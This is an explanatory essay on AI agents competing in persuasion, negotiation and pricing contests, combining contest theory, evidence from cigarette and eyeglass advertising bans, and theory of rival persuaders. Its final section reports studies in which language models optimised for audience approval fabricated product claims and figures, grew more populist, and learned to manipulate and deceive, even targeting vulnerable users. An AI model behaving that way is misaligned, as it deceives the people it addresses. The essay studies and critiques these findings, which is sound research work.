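# AI agents competing for their principals' share: arms races in persuasion and negotiation, and who else pays

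## What it means to send an AI agent into a contest over shares

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model with tools, that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out over many steps, such as searching, writing messages, bargaining and paying. Companies and consumers have started to use these agents in dealings where someone else wants the same money, either a competitor for the same customers or the other side of a sale. One side's gain is mostly the other's loss, and each has a reason to try harder when the other does. Part of the cost can fall on people outside the contest.

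AI agents have recently begun to shop on people's behalf. *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (Wilson, 2026) describes a ChatGPT Wallet that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, which lets agents help users choose products and complete purchases. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Adobe counted 693.4% more traffic from generative AI tools to US retail sites in the 2025 holiday season than a year earlier, though from a modest base. The paper also reports that Amazon now shows its customers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its software can buy tens of millions of these products for the customer.

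*When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens its account of agents in commerce with an everyday case. Someone asks a personal assistant to find a reliable sedan for under $35,000, and the assistant contacts three dealerships and talks to their sales agents. Two dealers, North and South, are enough here. Each has an AI agent whose job is to sell this person a car, and the person will buy only one.

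A *principal* is the person or firm an agent acts for. North is the principal of its sales agent, and the shopper is the principal of the assistant. North and South are *rivals* because they compete for the same customer. The shopper and North are *counterparties*, the two sides of a possible sale. It isn't always obvious who an agent's principal is. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* gives the example of a helpful agent that appears while someone is shopping for insurance online, compares policies and buys one, though the customer can't see whether it favours "sponsored" products.

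A *third party* is anyone affected by a contest who is neither a contestant nor a contestant's principal. The shopper is a third party while North and South compete for the sale, but becomes a principal once the shopper's assistant starts haggling with North. The third parties to the haggling are other people, such as the next customer, who may face a higher price because this shopper got a discount. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. If South's agent sends the shopper forty messages in an evening, the time the shopper loses to them is an externality of South's sales effort.

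*Surplus* is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. If the shopper would pay up to $35,000 for a car that North would sell for as little as $31,000, the surplus is $4,000. At any price in between, each side gets some of it.

### Persuading, haggling, pricing

The car example contains three different contests, and it matters a good deal which one the agents are in.

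In a persuasion contest, rivals try to move an audience that will choose between them. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) include advertising, litigation, lobbying and election campaigns, because in all of them the parties pay for arguments that work against each other. They work through the example of a trial, in which two sides spend money on evidence and the court uses it to update its belief about guilt before deciding. Spending more raises a side's chance of winning, but so does having the truth or the court's existing biases in its favor. Similarly, a car dealer starts with an advantage if its car is better or the shopper already likes the brand.

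Haggling is a contest between counterparties over a surplus. If they are negotiating only over price, every dollar the shopper saves is a dollar North doesn't get. Haggling also carries a risk that a persuasion contest doesn't, because if both sides hold out too long and the deal collapses, the whole $4,000 is lost.

Rivals in a pricing contest don't need to talk to anyone; they post prices, and customers buy from the cheapest. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes a simplified version in which 1,000 units sell each period at the lowest posted price *p*. Each unit is worth 0.36 to a buyer and costs 0.10 to supply. Consumers together get 1,000 × (0.36 − *p*) and firms get 1,000 × (*p* − 0.10). These always add up to 260, so the price only determines how that total is divided. Consumers kept 95% of it when copies of one pricing agent played each other, and 15%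 when copies of another did.

These structures differ in what happens if the contestants stop competing. Two dealers who agree to send fewer messages save money, and the shopper may well be grateful. If they instead stop undercutting each other, they also do better, but the shopper pays more. Economists call this *collusion*, in which rivals keep prices high together, either by agreement or because each has learned that doing so is profitable. So when contestants stop competing in some way, the effect on everybody else can be good or bad, depending on how they were competing.

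### Zero-sum for the contestants, something else for everyone

A *zero-sum contest* is a contest over a fixed prize, so one side can get a larger share only if the other gets a smaller one. The term applies only to the prize. If we also count the resources the contestants use and the effects on third parties, the total can be positive or negative.

The contest's net effect is negative if the effort uses labour and computing that could have made something useful, or if it wastes customers' time or misleads them. Some of the spending is income for whoever sells the advertising or the AI, but the labour and computing behind it could still have been used for something else. The net effect is positive if customers gain more than the effort costs, as when an advertisement tells them about a lower price they didn't know of.

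Haggling can enlarge the total more directly, because most deals have more than one term. *Expanding the Pie*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, uses the example of a private car sale in which the seller cares about closing quickly and the buyer about flexible payment. A slightly higher price with the right terms leaves both better off. In the North deal, suppose closing this week is worth $600 to North and costs the shopper $100 in inconvenience (both numbers are invented). If they agree to close this week, the surplus grows from $4,000 to $4,500, and both gain at some price.

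But finding such trades requires revealing information that a counterparty can use. Michael Wheeler of Harvard Business School, quoted by the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, warns that 70% of a small pie can beat 50% of a slightly larger one. Here that would be $2,800 against $2,250. An agent instructed to win as much as possible for its principal may therefore have good reason to keep quiet, even if the extra $500 is never created.

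### The standard model of a contest

Economists mostly analyse contests over a prize with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*. Side 1 puts in effort *x*₁ and side 2 puts in *x*₂, each unit of effort costs *c*, and each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, notes that one can read the share either as a fraction of a divisible prize or as the probability of winning all of it. Side 1 ends up with

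$$u_1 = V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2} - c\,x_1 .$$

Skaperdas and Vaidya derive this link between shares and relative effort by assuming that the audience weighs the ratio of the two sides' evidence and that the contestants are unsure where the audience stands initially. If the contestants knew exactly, the side that put in more effort would win everything.

Side 1 raises its effort until one more unit brings in just what it costs. Differentiating with respect to *x*₁ gives

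$$V\,\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c .$$

Side 2 faces the mirror image of this condition, so with equal costs both choose the same *x*. The left-hand side becomes *V*/(4*x*), and therefore

$$x = \frac{V}{4c}, \qquad c\,x = \frac{V}{4}.$$

Each side spends a quarter of the prize, wins half of it, and nets a quarter. If neither had spent anything, each would have kept half. Corchón remarks that all the contenders in a symmetric contest would be better off under a ban, since they spend only to keep the chance they already had.

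The spending does not depend on *c* because only relative effort matters. Effort can therefore be measured in dollars. If everyone's dollars buy twice as much effort, the ratio of dollars stays the same, and so does the whole problem.

Now suppose that North and South compete for customers worth $900,000 a year in profit, and that their effort consists of sales messages, which cost $1 each. Each dealer sends 225,000 messages, spends $225,000, collects $450,000 and nets $225,000. AI then halves the cost of a message, first for North and later for South.

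| Cost per message | Messages (North / South) | Each side spends | North's share | Net (North / South) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for both | 225,000 / 225,000 | $225,000 | one half | $225,000 / $225,000 |
| $0.50 for North, $1 for South | 400,000 / 200,000 | $200,000 | two thirds | $400,000 / $100,000 |
| $0.50 for both | 450,000 / 450,000 | $225,000 | one half | $225,000 / $225,000 |

The middle row comes from the same two conditions, with different costs on the right-hand sides. Dividing one condition by the other shows that North sends twice as many messages as South, so North's share is two thirds. The two dealers still spend equal amounts. Corchón's analysis implies that this holds for any two contestants who value the prize equally and whose shares depend only on relative effort.

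Read from top to bottom, the table shows an *arms race*, a sequence in which each side raises its effort because the other has, with little or no lasting gain in share. North has a strong reason to adopt the AI, which adds $175,000 to its profit. South then has a strong reason to follow, because doing so raises its profit from $100,000 back to $225,000. Both dealers end up with the same money they started with, less whatever they paid for the AI, and the town receives 900,000 messages a year instead of 450,000. If each message does ten cents' worth of harm in wasted attention, the annual harm rises from $45,000 to $90,000, none of which appears in the dealers' accounts.

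Effort is *V*/(4*c*), so it grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. Something similar may already be happening in research funding. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a dramatic surge in proposals that observers associate with AI, which might bring the cost of effort close to zero.

The figure of a quarter each is less robust than the invariance. With *N* equal contestants, total spending is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the prize, so two rivals together spend half of it and ten spend nine tenths. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the more general rate, (1/*γ*)(*N* − 1)/*N*, where *γ* is 1 if each extra unit of effort costs the same and larger if each extra unit costs more than the last. At *γ* = 2, two rivals together spend a quarter of the prize. Spending also depends on how strongly the audience responds to effort. In Corchón's case, where effort enters the share as *x* to the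 power *ε*, each of two sides spends *ε*/4 of the prize. So AI that makes messages cheaper for both sides leaves spending unchanged, while AI that makes customers more responsive to effort increases it. In the laboratory experiments that *evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews, people frequently spend more than the theory predicts.

### Where real contests depart from the model

The derivation assumes a fixed prize, two equally skilled sides that each choose their effort independently, and effort that gives no one any information. Every case below violates at least one of these assumptions.

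The assumption that the prize is fixed is doubtful for cigarettes, because advertising might recruit new smokers as well as move existing ones between brands. It fails for agents that haggle in tournaments and simulated shops, because they can lose a deal altogether or find a better one. In disputes over medical bills, a hospital's software may be able to raise both the amount in dispute and the hospital's chance of collecting it.

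The assumption of equal skill fails wherever there is a *capability gap*, a difference in skill between the models that represent the two sides. The haggling tournaments and the office markets in which Claude agents traded for people are two places to look for one. In Tullock's terms, a more capable agent is roughly one with a lower *c*, so the middle row of the table is a first guess at what it would win. The guess is rough because bargaining over one surplus is a different game from racing to send messages.

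The assumption that effort informs nobody is doubtful, because effort can inform people or mislead them. Eyeglass advertising could tell customers about prices. Language models trained to win customers, votes or attention could make false claims, in which case harm per message would rise along with the number of messages. When sellers' agents pitch to buyers' agents, how the buyers' agents interpret a pitch also becomes part of the contest. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) analyzes a case of this kind in academic peer review. AI makes it easier for authors to polish their papers and for reviewers to produce something that merely resembles a review, and the benefit of polishing depends on how much care reviewers take. The standard model can't represent that dependence, because it fixes in advance how effort turns into success.

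The simulated vending businesses and the pricing algorithms test the assumption that each side chooses on its own, since rivals who meet repeatedly may learn not to compete.

The last premise is that each contestant counts only its own money. An agent that passed up a profitable message to avoid harming the shopper would be exercising *restraint*, which would change the calculations.

### What economists expect

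Economists who have written about markets with agents on both sides expect large savings. They are much less sure who will keep them.

The savings come from lower transaction costs, meaning the expense of finding out prices, negotiating terms and checking that people keep to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect these costs to fall dramatically. An agent can collect many quotes in parallel and keep bargaining for months. But this ease also causes problems. Job seekers who can tailor applications with almost no effort may send employers so many that the right candidate becomes harder to find. When shoppers get better at finding good deals, firms may make their prices harder to compare. Both cases have the same structure as the two-dealer table, with applications or obscure fees in place of messages.

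Shahidi and colleagues also ask what such agents will cost. The best human advocates are expensive in adversarial settings because they are scarce. Software can be copied freely, which should lower the price. But if an agent does better with more computing power, the price might rise with the stakes of the transaction. The Tullock model suggests this second outcome, because the size of the prize determines spending when relative performance decides who wins.

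Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, start from Thomas Schelling's observation that you can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. There are limits to doing this with human negotiators, but a principal can, in theory, simply choose an AI agent's preferences. The main strategic decision then comes before the bargaining, when each side chooses how stubborn its agent will be. If the shopper's assistant won't accept less than $3,000 of the $4,000 surplus and North's agent is accommodating, the shopper does very well. But North can reason the same way, and if both agents insist on $3,000, they will never reach a deal and both sides lose the surplus. Hadfield and Koh raise this "race to the bottom" as a possibility and don't claim to have shown that it will happen. They are also concerned about collusion, which could happen if a single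 supplier sells rival firms agents that are good at keeping prices up together.

In theory, better-informed shoppers do not necessarily make sellers compete harder. In the model in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), easier search helps consumers or leaves them no worse off when the firms are of one type and set their own prices, but more informative search can hurt consumers by weakening competition between firms. Guo and colleagues find that prices can also rise in a market with three grades of product. An AI assistant shows the middle-grade product to both bargain hunters and wealthier customers, but the seller has to charge everyone the same price. Cutting that price to win the bargain hunters would mean earning less from the wealthier customers, so the seller may choose not to.

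There is little evidence on who ends up with the money. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated car-rental markets in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers, and gave assistants to half the renters. When the sellers' behaviour was held fixed, an assistant that could act for its renter saved $13.70 per renter-day. When the sellers could adapt, they cut their hidden fees but raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.70. A forecast that Huang and Xiao had calibrated beforehand predicted that renters without assistants would pay an extra $3.60 a day, but across thirty markets the extra cost was about $0.40, with an interval that included zero. That is mildly reassuring about bystanders, but the simulated renters read the fine print far more often than real shoppers do, on 82.5% of days compared with rates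 of 0.1% to 1% in field studies.

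## Cigarettes and eyeglasses: what rival advertising did before AI

The evidence on ordinary advertising is older than the evidence on AI agents. It is also much better, because governments have sometimes banned competing companies from advertising and economists could see what changed. Two American cases point in opposite directions. Cigarette companies seem to have earned more after Congress banned their broadcast commercials, while eyeglass buyers paid more in states where sellers could not advertise.

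### The broadcast ban of 1971

The tobacco industry spent 82% of its marketing money on advertisements in 1970. Companies had to keep advertising because the effect wore off. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), a survey of the field, cites one estimate that a cigarette brand's advertising lost about 60% of its effect in a year, and another of 80% or more. Much of the advertising also seems to have cancelled out rivals' advertising. An Australian study that Bagwell summarises found that new cigarette makers advertised to win market share, and established ones then advertised more to keep theirs.

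President Nixon signed the US ban on cigarette commercials on April 1, 1970. It took effect on January 2, 1971, after a month's delay that EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* attributes to certain televised events. Philip Morris spent $1.25 million on three talk shows on New Year's Day, the last day before the ban, according to Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*.

Economists can read the ban on television advertising as the end of an arms race. A company that left television on its own would have risked losing smokers to the companies that stayed. The law took every company off television at once, so each could save the money without losing share. Industry spending on advertising fell sharply, and Bagwell cites a 1991 study by Eckard that found higher profit margins after the ban. EBSCO notes that cigarette sales rose at first. A 1979 article hosted by the Cato Institute treats the episode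 as an industry using regulation for its own ends.

Advertising spending passed its pre-ban level within five years, according to *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, a study in the RAND Journal of Economics. Its model of competing firms attributes 74% of the rebound to the dynamics of the industry and 26% to learning, presumably about how to sell through print and billboards. The standard contest model predicts roughly such a rebound if losing a channel only makes persuasion more expensive for everyone, since spending in that model doesn't depend on the cost of effort. But *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that sales responded less to advertising after the ban, which should have kept spending down.

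Weaker competition may also explain the higher margins. A new brand needs some way to tell smokers that it exists, and the ban ruled out television and radio. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* found that smokers became significantly more likely to stay with their usual brand, and *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had stimulated competition in the industry before the ban. If weaker competition raised margins, the companies gained at their customers' expense as well as by saving on commercials. However, the 1986 study also found that demand became more sensitive to price, which would normally hold margins down.

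The effect on smoking itself is the hardest part to establish, because the ban took anti-smoking advertisements off the air along with cigarette commercials. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* recounts that from 1968 through 1970, broadcasters had to air one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements. The rise in sales could mean that the commercials had only moved smokers between brands. It could equally mean that the commercials had recruited smokers, and that the loss of the anti-smoking messages hid the benefit of ending the commercials.

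Statistical studies haven't settled this. Of the US cigarette studies Bagwell lists, one found that total sales rise with industry advertising and three found no such effect. The 1999 study found no significant effect on demand before or after the ban. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimated that spending $1.5 billion on public education over five years could cut tobacco use by about 2%, so the lost messages may well have mattered. They expected a ban on outdoor advertising alone to change little. Because the 1971 ban covered the whole country on one day, researchers have no unaffected group of American smokers for comparison.

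### Eyeglass prices with and without advertising

Benham (1972), in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, had the opposite problem, because the study could compare places but not the periods before and after a change in the rules. In 1963 some states let sellers of eyeglasses advertise freely while others banned it. Arkansas law even covered window displays. Using a national survey of what people spent on glasses that year, Benham compared 50 buyers in states with total bans with 127 in states with no restrictions.

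The first group paid $33.04 on average and the second $26.34. The difference of $6.70, or about 25%, grew to $7.48 after Benham adjusted for income, age, sex and family size. The gap was $19.50 between North Carolina, which was very restrictive, and Texas and the District of Columbia, which weren't. Benham treated that as an upper bound, because North Carolina had other laws that would raise prices.

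His explanation is that a low-price seller needs many customers, so it has to draw them from a wide area, and they won't come if they haven't heard of it. Clinics and commercial firms supplied 36% of buyers where sellers could advertise and 15% where they couldn't. The one large firm that would disclose its advertising costs put them at about $2 a pair, well below the price difference.

The cheaper glasses might have been worse, and the survey hadn't recorded quality. So in 1971 Benham's study collected quotes for one specification from nineteen sellers. They averaged $31.70 in New Mexico, which restricted advertising, and $25.90 in Texas. A more serious worry is that states that banned advertising might also have protected opticians and optometrists in other ways. The result was essentially unchanged when the analysis included the number of both per head, but Benham admitted he couldn't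 rule out other restrictions.

Staff economists at the Federal Trade Commission tested quality much more thoroughly. For *Effects of Restrictions on Advertising and Commercial Practice in the Professions* (1980), Bond, Kwoka and colleagues sent out nineteen interviewers posing as customers. Optometry schools had taught the interviewers what a full eye examination includes and had examined them beforehand to provide a correct prescription for comparison.

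| Where the interviewers bought | Examination and glasses | Thoroughness of examination (out of 100) | Appropriate prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive cities, all optometrists | $94.46 | 58.5 | 82% |
| Unrestrictive cities, all optometrists | $70.72 | 61.6 | 88% |
| – those who did not advertise | $73.44 | 70.0 | 88% |
| – those who advertised | $63.57 | 47.4 | 90% |
| – large chains | $61.37 | 51.6 | 86% |

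The prices come from the most and least restrictive cities, and the other columns from somewhat broader groups. Average quality was no lower where sellers advertised. Even optometrists who didn't advertise charged about $21 less in those places than those in restrictive cities, which suggests that their rivals' advertising pushed their prices down too.

Advertising doesn't explain the whole price difference, since the restrictive cities also had no large chains. A later Federal Trade Commission document puts the total difference at 33.6% and attributes 17.9 points of it to the missing chains. The classification of cities is also questionable. *The Effect of Commercial Practice Restrictions* (Haas-Wilson, 1986) points out that the 1980 study put Seattle among the least restrictive cities, although optometrists there faced three kinds of restriction on how they did business, and Little Rock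 among the most restrictive, although optometrists there faced only one.

By then Benham's result had influenced the law. Kobayashi and Muris recount in *I Can See Clearly Now* that the Supreme Court used it in its 1977 ruling that a legal clinic could advertise.

A cleaner test became possible in May 1996, when the same court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. For *The Effect of Price Advertising on Prices*, Milyo and Waldfogel (1999) had started recording prices a year earlier, often by memorising them because shopkeepers objected. They collected 6,480 prices from 115 stores in Rhode Island and neighbouring Massachusetts, where price advertising was already legal. They could therefore compare Rhode Island's prices before and after the ruling, using Massachusetts as a comparison group.

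Stores cut the prices of the products they advertised by more than 20%. Other prices didn't change, and the overall fall in the first year was too small to distinguish from zero, though the cross-state studies would suggest a much larger one. Shoppers may still have gained, because the stores that advertised in newspapers were already cheaper and seem to have drawn more customers. Milyo and Waldfogel had no sales figures, so they used lottery tickets, which nearly every liquor store also sold, as a proxy for customer numbers. The nine newspaper advertisers' share of ticket sales in the sample rose from 16.4% in 1995 to 18.4% in mid-1997.

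### Advertising that shifts share and advertising that informs

About a century ago, the economist Alfred Marshall distinguished "constructive" from "combative" advertising. As Bagwell explains it, constructive advertising tells people what exists and where to find it, while combative advertising uses repetition to move buyers from one firm to another. Cigarette commercials look mostly combative and eyeglass advertising mostly constructive.

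The two overlap, though, since the Rhode Island stores took customers from their rivals by informing those customers. An advertisement's wording is a poor guide to whether the customers who switch end up with something better, which is what matters. Benham looked through a week of 1963 newspapers from several Illinois cities and found that few eyeglass advertisements mentioned price. Prices were also just slightly higher in states that banned only price advertising than in states with no ban, though that estimate depends heavily on New York. Perhaps people only needed to learn that a large, cheap seller existed.

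The link between advertising and profits seems to depend on who is advertising. Bagwell describes a study by Boyer in which heavier advertising went with higher profits among makers of consumer goods, but with slightly lower profits in retailing and services. This fits the contrast between cigarette makers and opticians.

Competing firms' opinions of an advertising ban are little help in judging it. Established optometrists supported the restrictions on eyeglass advertising, and Benham's figures suggest that they profited from them. Cigarette companies may also have profited from the ban on their own advertising. Both rules protected firms from rivals, but only the eyeglass evidence clearly shows what customers lost.

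### When rival persuaders tell the audience more

In theory, rivalry between persuaders can have benefits beyond its effect on prices. In their slides *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica note that adversarial trials, free-speech law and rules on media ownership all assume that competing advocates bring out more information. Economists have worked out when this is true.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), studied persuaders who can stay silent but cannot lie, because the audience can verify whatever they say. Suppose the car dealers North and South from the earlier example each have a used car at the same price, with an inspection report that scores it from 0 to 10. Both dealers have seen both reports. North's car scores 3 and South's scores 4. A trusting shopper assumes a car scores 5 if she hasn't seen its report.

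If only North talks to the shopper, it withholds its report and the shopper overrates its car. But South gains by showing the shopper that report, and the shopper then buys the better car. This works whichever car is better, because the dealer with the better car wants the shopper to compare them.

A suspicious shopper could work out what a dealer's report says without South's help. A dealer with a 10 would show it, so silence means 9 or less. A dealer with a 9 would then show it too, to avoid being taken for something worse, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number until silence can only mean a 0. This works only if the shopper knows that the dealer has a report. Rivalry can replace this reasoning only if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

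Suppose that neither car is worth its price unless it scores at least 5. The trusting shopper should walk away, but still believes South's car is a 5. North could reveal that it is really a 4, but that wouldn't win North a sale. Cigarette companies were in a similar position because they competed over brands but all wanted people to smoke. A company with a less harmful cigarette might have wanted to say so, but the case for quitting had to come from someone who didn't sell cigarettes, as it did in the anti-smoking broadcasts.

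*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) analyses persuaders who start with no private knowledge and choose what information to produce. Suppose 30 of every 100 cars like North's are sound, and a shopper gains $1,000 by buying a sound one and loses $1,000 by buying a faulty one. Without a test, nobody buys. North can commission a lenient test that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 faulty ones. A car that passes then has an even chance of being sound, which is just enough to make a shopper willing to buy. North sells the 60 cars that pass, and its customers' gains and losses cancel out.

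Suppose South, which wants those customers, commissions a second test of North's cars. An accurate test exposes the 30 faulty cars that passed the first one. Any result that leaves shoppers in doubt gives one of the dealers a reason to order another test. That dealer is South if shoppers are inclined to buy North's cars, and North if they aren't. The testing stops only when shoppers know exactly which cars are faulty. North then sells 30 cars, and its customers are $30,000 better off.

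The result depends on South being able to test North's cars. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each persuader, whatever the others do, can alone bring the audience to any feasible outcome that is more informative. Competition then never leaves the audience less informed than collusion between the persuaders would, though it can when the condition fails. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) covers cases like this example, where persuaders can run any test they like and more competition tends to reveal more.

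Weaker versions of the result hold in other settings. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader can disclose only the quality of its own proposal. Each reveals more as rivals are added, but they reveal everything only as the number of rivals approaches infinity. In the laboratory test reported in *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), adding a second persuader gave the audience more information and higher earnings, though some information stayed hidden.

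None of this holds if the persuaders can make up their results, and adding more persuaders then adds no information. North would pass all 100 of its cars and South would fail all 100. If shoppers know this, they learn nothing and buy nothing, so even the 30 sound cars go unsold. If they believe North, they buy all 100 and end up $40,000 worse off in total. The argument from silence also fails, because a dealer with a 3 can announce a 10.

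The audience can often check some things but not others. Anyone can read the price of a pair of glasses, but few people can tell whether an eye examination was thorough, which is why Bond and colleagues had to train their buyers. Optometrists who advertised and chains charged less than their neighbours and gave less thorough examinations, but their prescriptions were about as good. Because the buyers were researchers, the study does not show whether real customers knew they were getting a less thorough examination.

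## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

The effect of rival persuaders on an audience depends largely on whether the audience can catch them lying. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users who couldn't. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that pushes everyone into sacrificing something they value. As the models became more persuasive, they also tended to write more misleading or inflammatory messages. This effect is less consistent than the abstract suggests, and competition may explain little of it.

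### How the models learned to win

El and Zou used two small models that anyone can download and modify, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from the biographies of real congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source texts.

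The audience was 20 personas from a dataset of film characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. One was Dorothy, who lives in Kansas and has to get back to her aunt and uncle. Each persona read two messages, wrote down some thoughts about them and had to pick one, so the total number of picks to compete for was fixed.

Suppose the product is a case for a Garmin watch. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the simpler training method, the model writes some reasoning and a pitch, then does the same again from scratch. The 20 personas vote. The researchers discard the losing pitch and keep the winner, together with the reasoning that led to it. After doing this for 1,024 products, they adjust the model to make the winning texts more probable, which means minimising

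$$L_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a)\big].$$

Here *a* is the product description, *m*_win is the winning reasoning and pitch, and *π* is the probability the model assigns to that text. The model learns to imitate the whole winning pitch, so if a pitch won because of its opening line but also contained a false claim, training reinforces both.

*Text feedback* adds a second exercise. The model sees both pitches and also learns to predict what each persona wrote about them:

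$$L_{\text{TF}} = L_{\text{RFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big].$$

The *t*ᵢ are the personas' written thoughts. El and Zou set *λ*, the weight on this exercise, to 1. Unlike a vote, a persona's comments may show which part of a pitch appealed to it.

The trained and untrained versions then wrote messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and the personas chose between the messages. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judged whether each message was harmful.

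| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: wins | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
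| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media: wins | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
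| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Wins are against the untrained version of the same model, and the figures in brackets are relative changes.

In the Garmin example, the untrained model didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it claimed that the case was silicone, which the product description never said. A campaign speech that had praised a "defender of our Constitution" became an attack on the "radical progressive left". A post about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80, while the article it was based on said "at least 78".

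### How much harm, and how sure

El and Zou count harm as rising in nine of ten cases, where a case is one model and one kind of harm, and the table supports that count. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both training methods even though Llama won more often. Harm rose in 18 of the table's 20 cells, which list the two methods separately.

But most of the increases are small. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine in 1,024 to about fifteen, while its sales hardly improved. Six extra pitches could easily be chance. If each message is treated as an independent draw, the only increases in the table clearly larger than sampling noise are in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 41 and 49. Llama's fall from about 80 such posts to 57 is less likely to be chance than any of the remaining increases.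 The fact that so many of the changes are in the same direction is some evidence of a real effect, though several of them come from the same trained models.

In their abstract, El and Zou pair gains with harms from a different model or training method, except in the social media figures. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama after text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. The mismatch doesn't always exaggerate the harm, since Llama's own election disinformation rose by 26.2%.

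The gains and harms are also reported in different units. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the harms are relative increases from a low base. After text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of the sales contests, a gain of 5.9 points, and its rate of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points, or about three more in 1,024. Deception can therefore explain very little of the gain.

The judge's definitions also affect the results. "Disinformation" means any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source, so it includes correct figures from the model's memory but excludes false claims without numbers. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which about a quarter of the untrained models' speeches already contained. Human annotators agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, on 88 of 100 examples. However, only ten of these were sales pitches without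 misrepresentation, too few to rule out that the judge wrongly flags one honest pitch in a hundred. That error rate would account for Qwen's whole starting rate of misrepresentation.

El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won more often in all twelve combinations of model, task and method, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every comparison, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement on social media mostly fell. Llama won 55.1% and 55.8% of the social media contests against its untrained version under the two methods while writing less disinformation than before, so a model can apparently learn to win more often without writing more disinformation.

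### Is competition to blame?

El and Zou have no comparison group trained without competition. Their training also involved little competition, since both pitches came from the same model and described the same product, and no opponent changed its approach in response. A monopolist could use the same procedure to choose between two drafts of an advertisement.

The setting also has no rival who gains by exposing a lie, which is what makes rivalry useful in the theory of competing persuaders. The personas never saw the original product description, and neither pitch was written in response to the other. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications, since they can draw on outside knowledge.

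Several studies have found similar harm without a rival. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and behave properly with the rest.

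Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror, and no one argued for the defence. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented claims easier to spot than in an open-ended sales pitch. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. When that belief started at 10%, training increased the rise from 37 to 86 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

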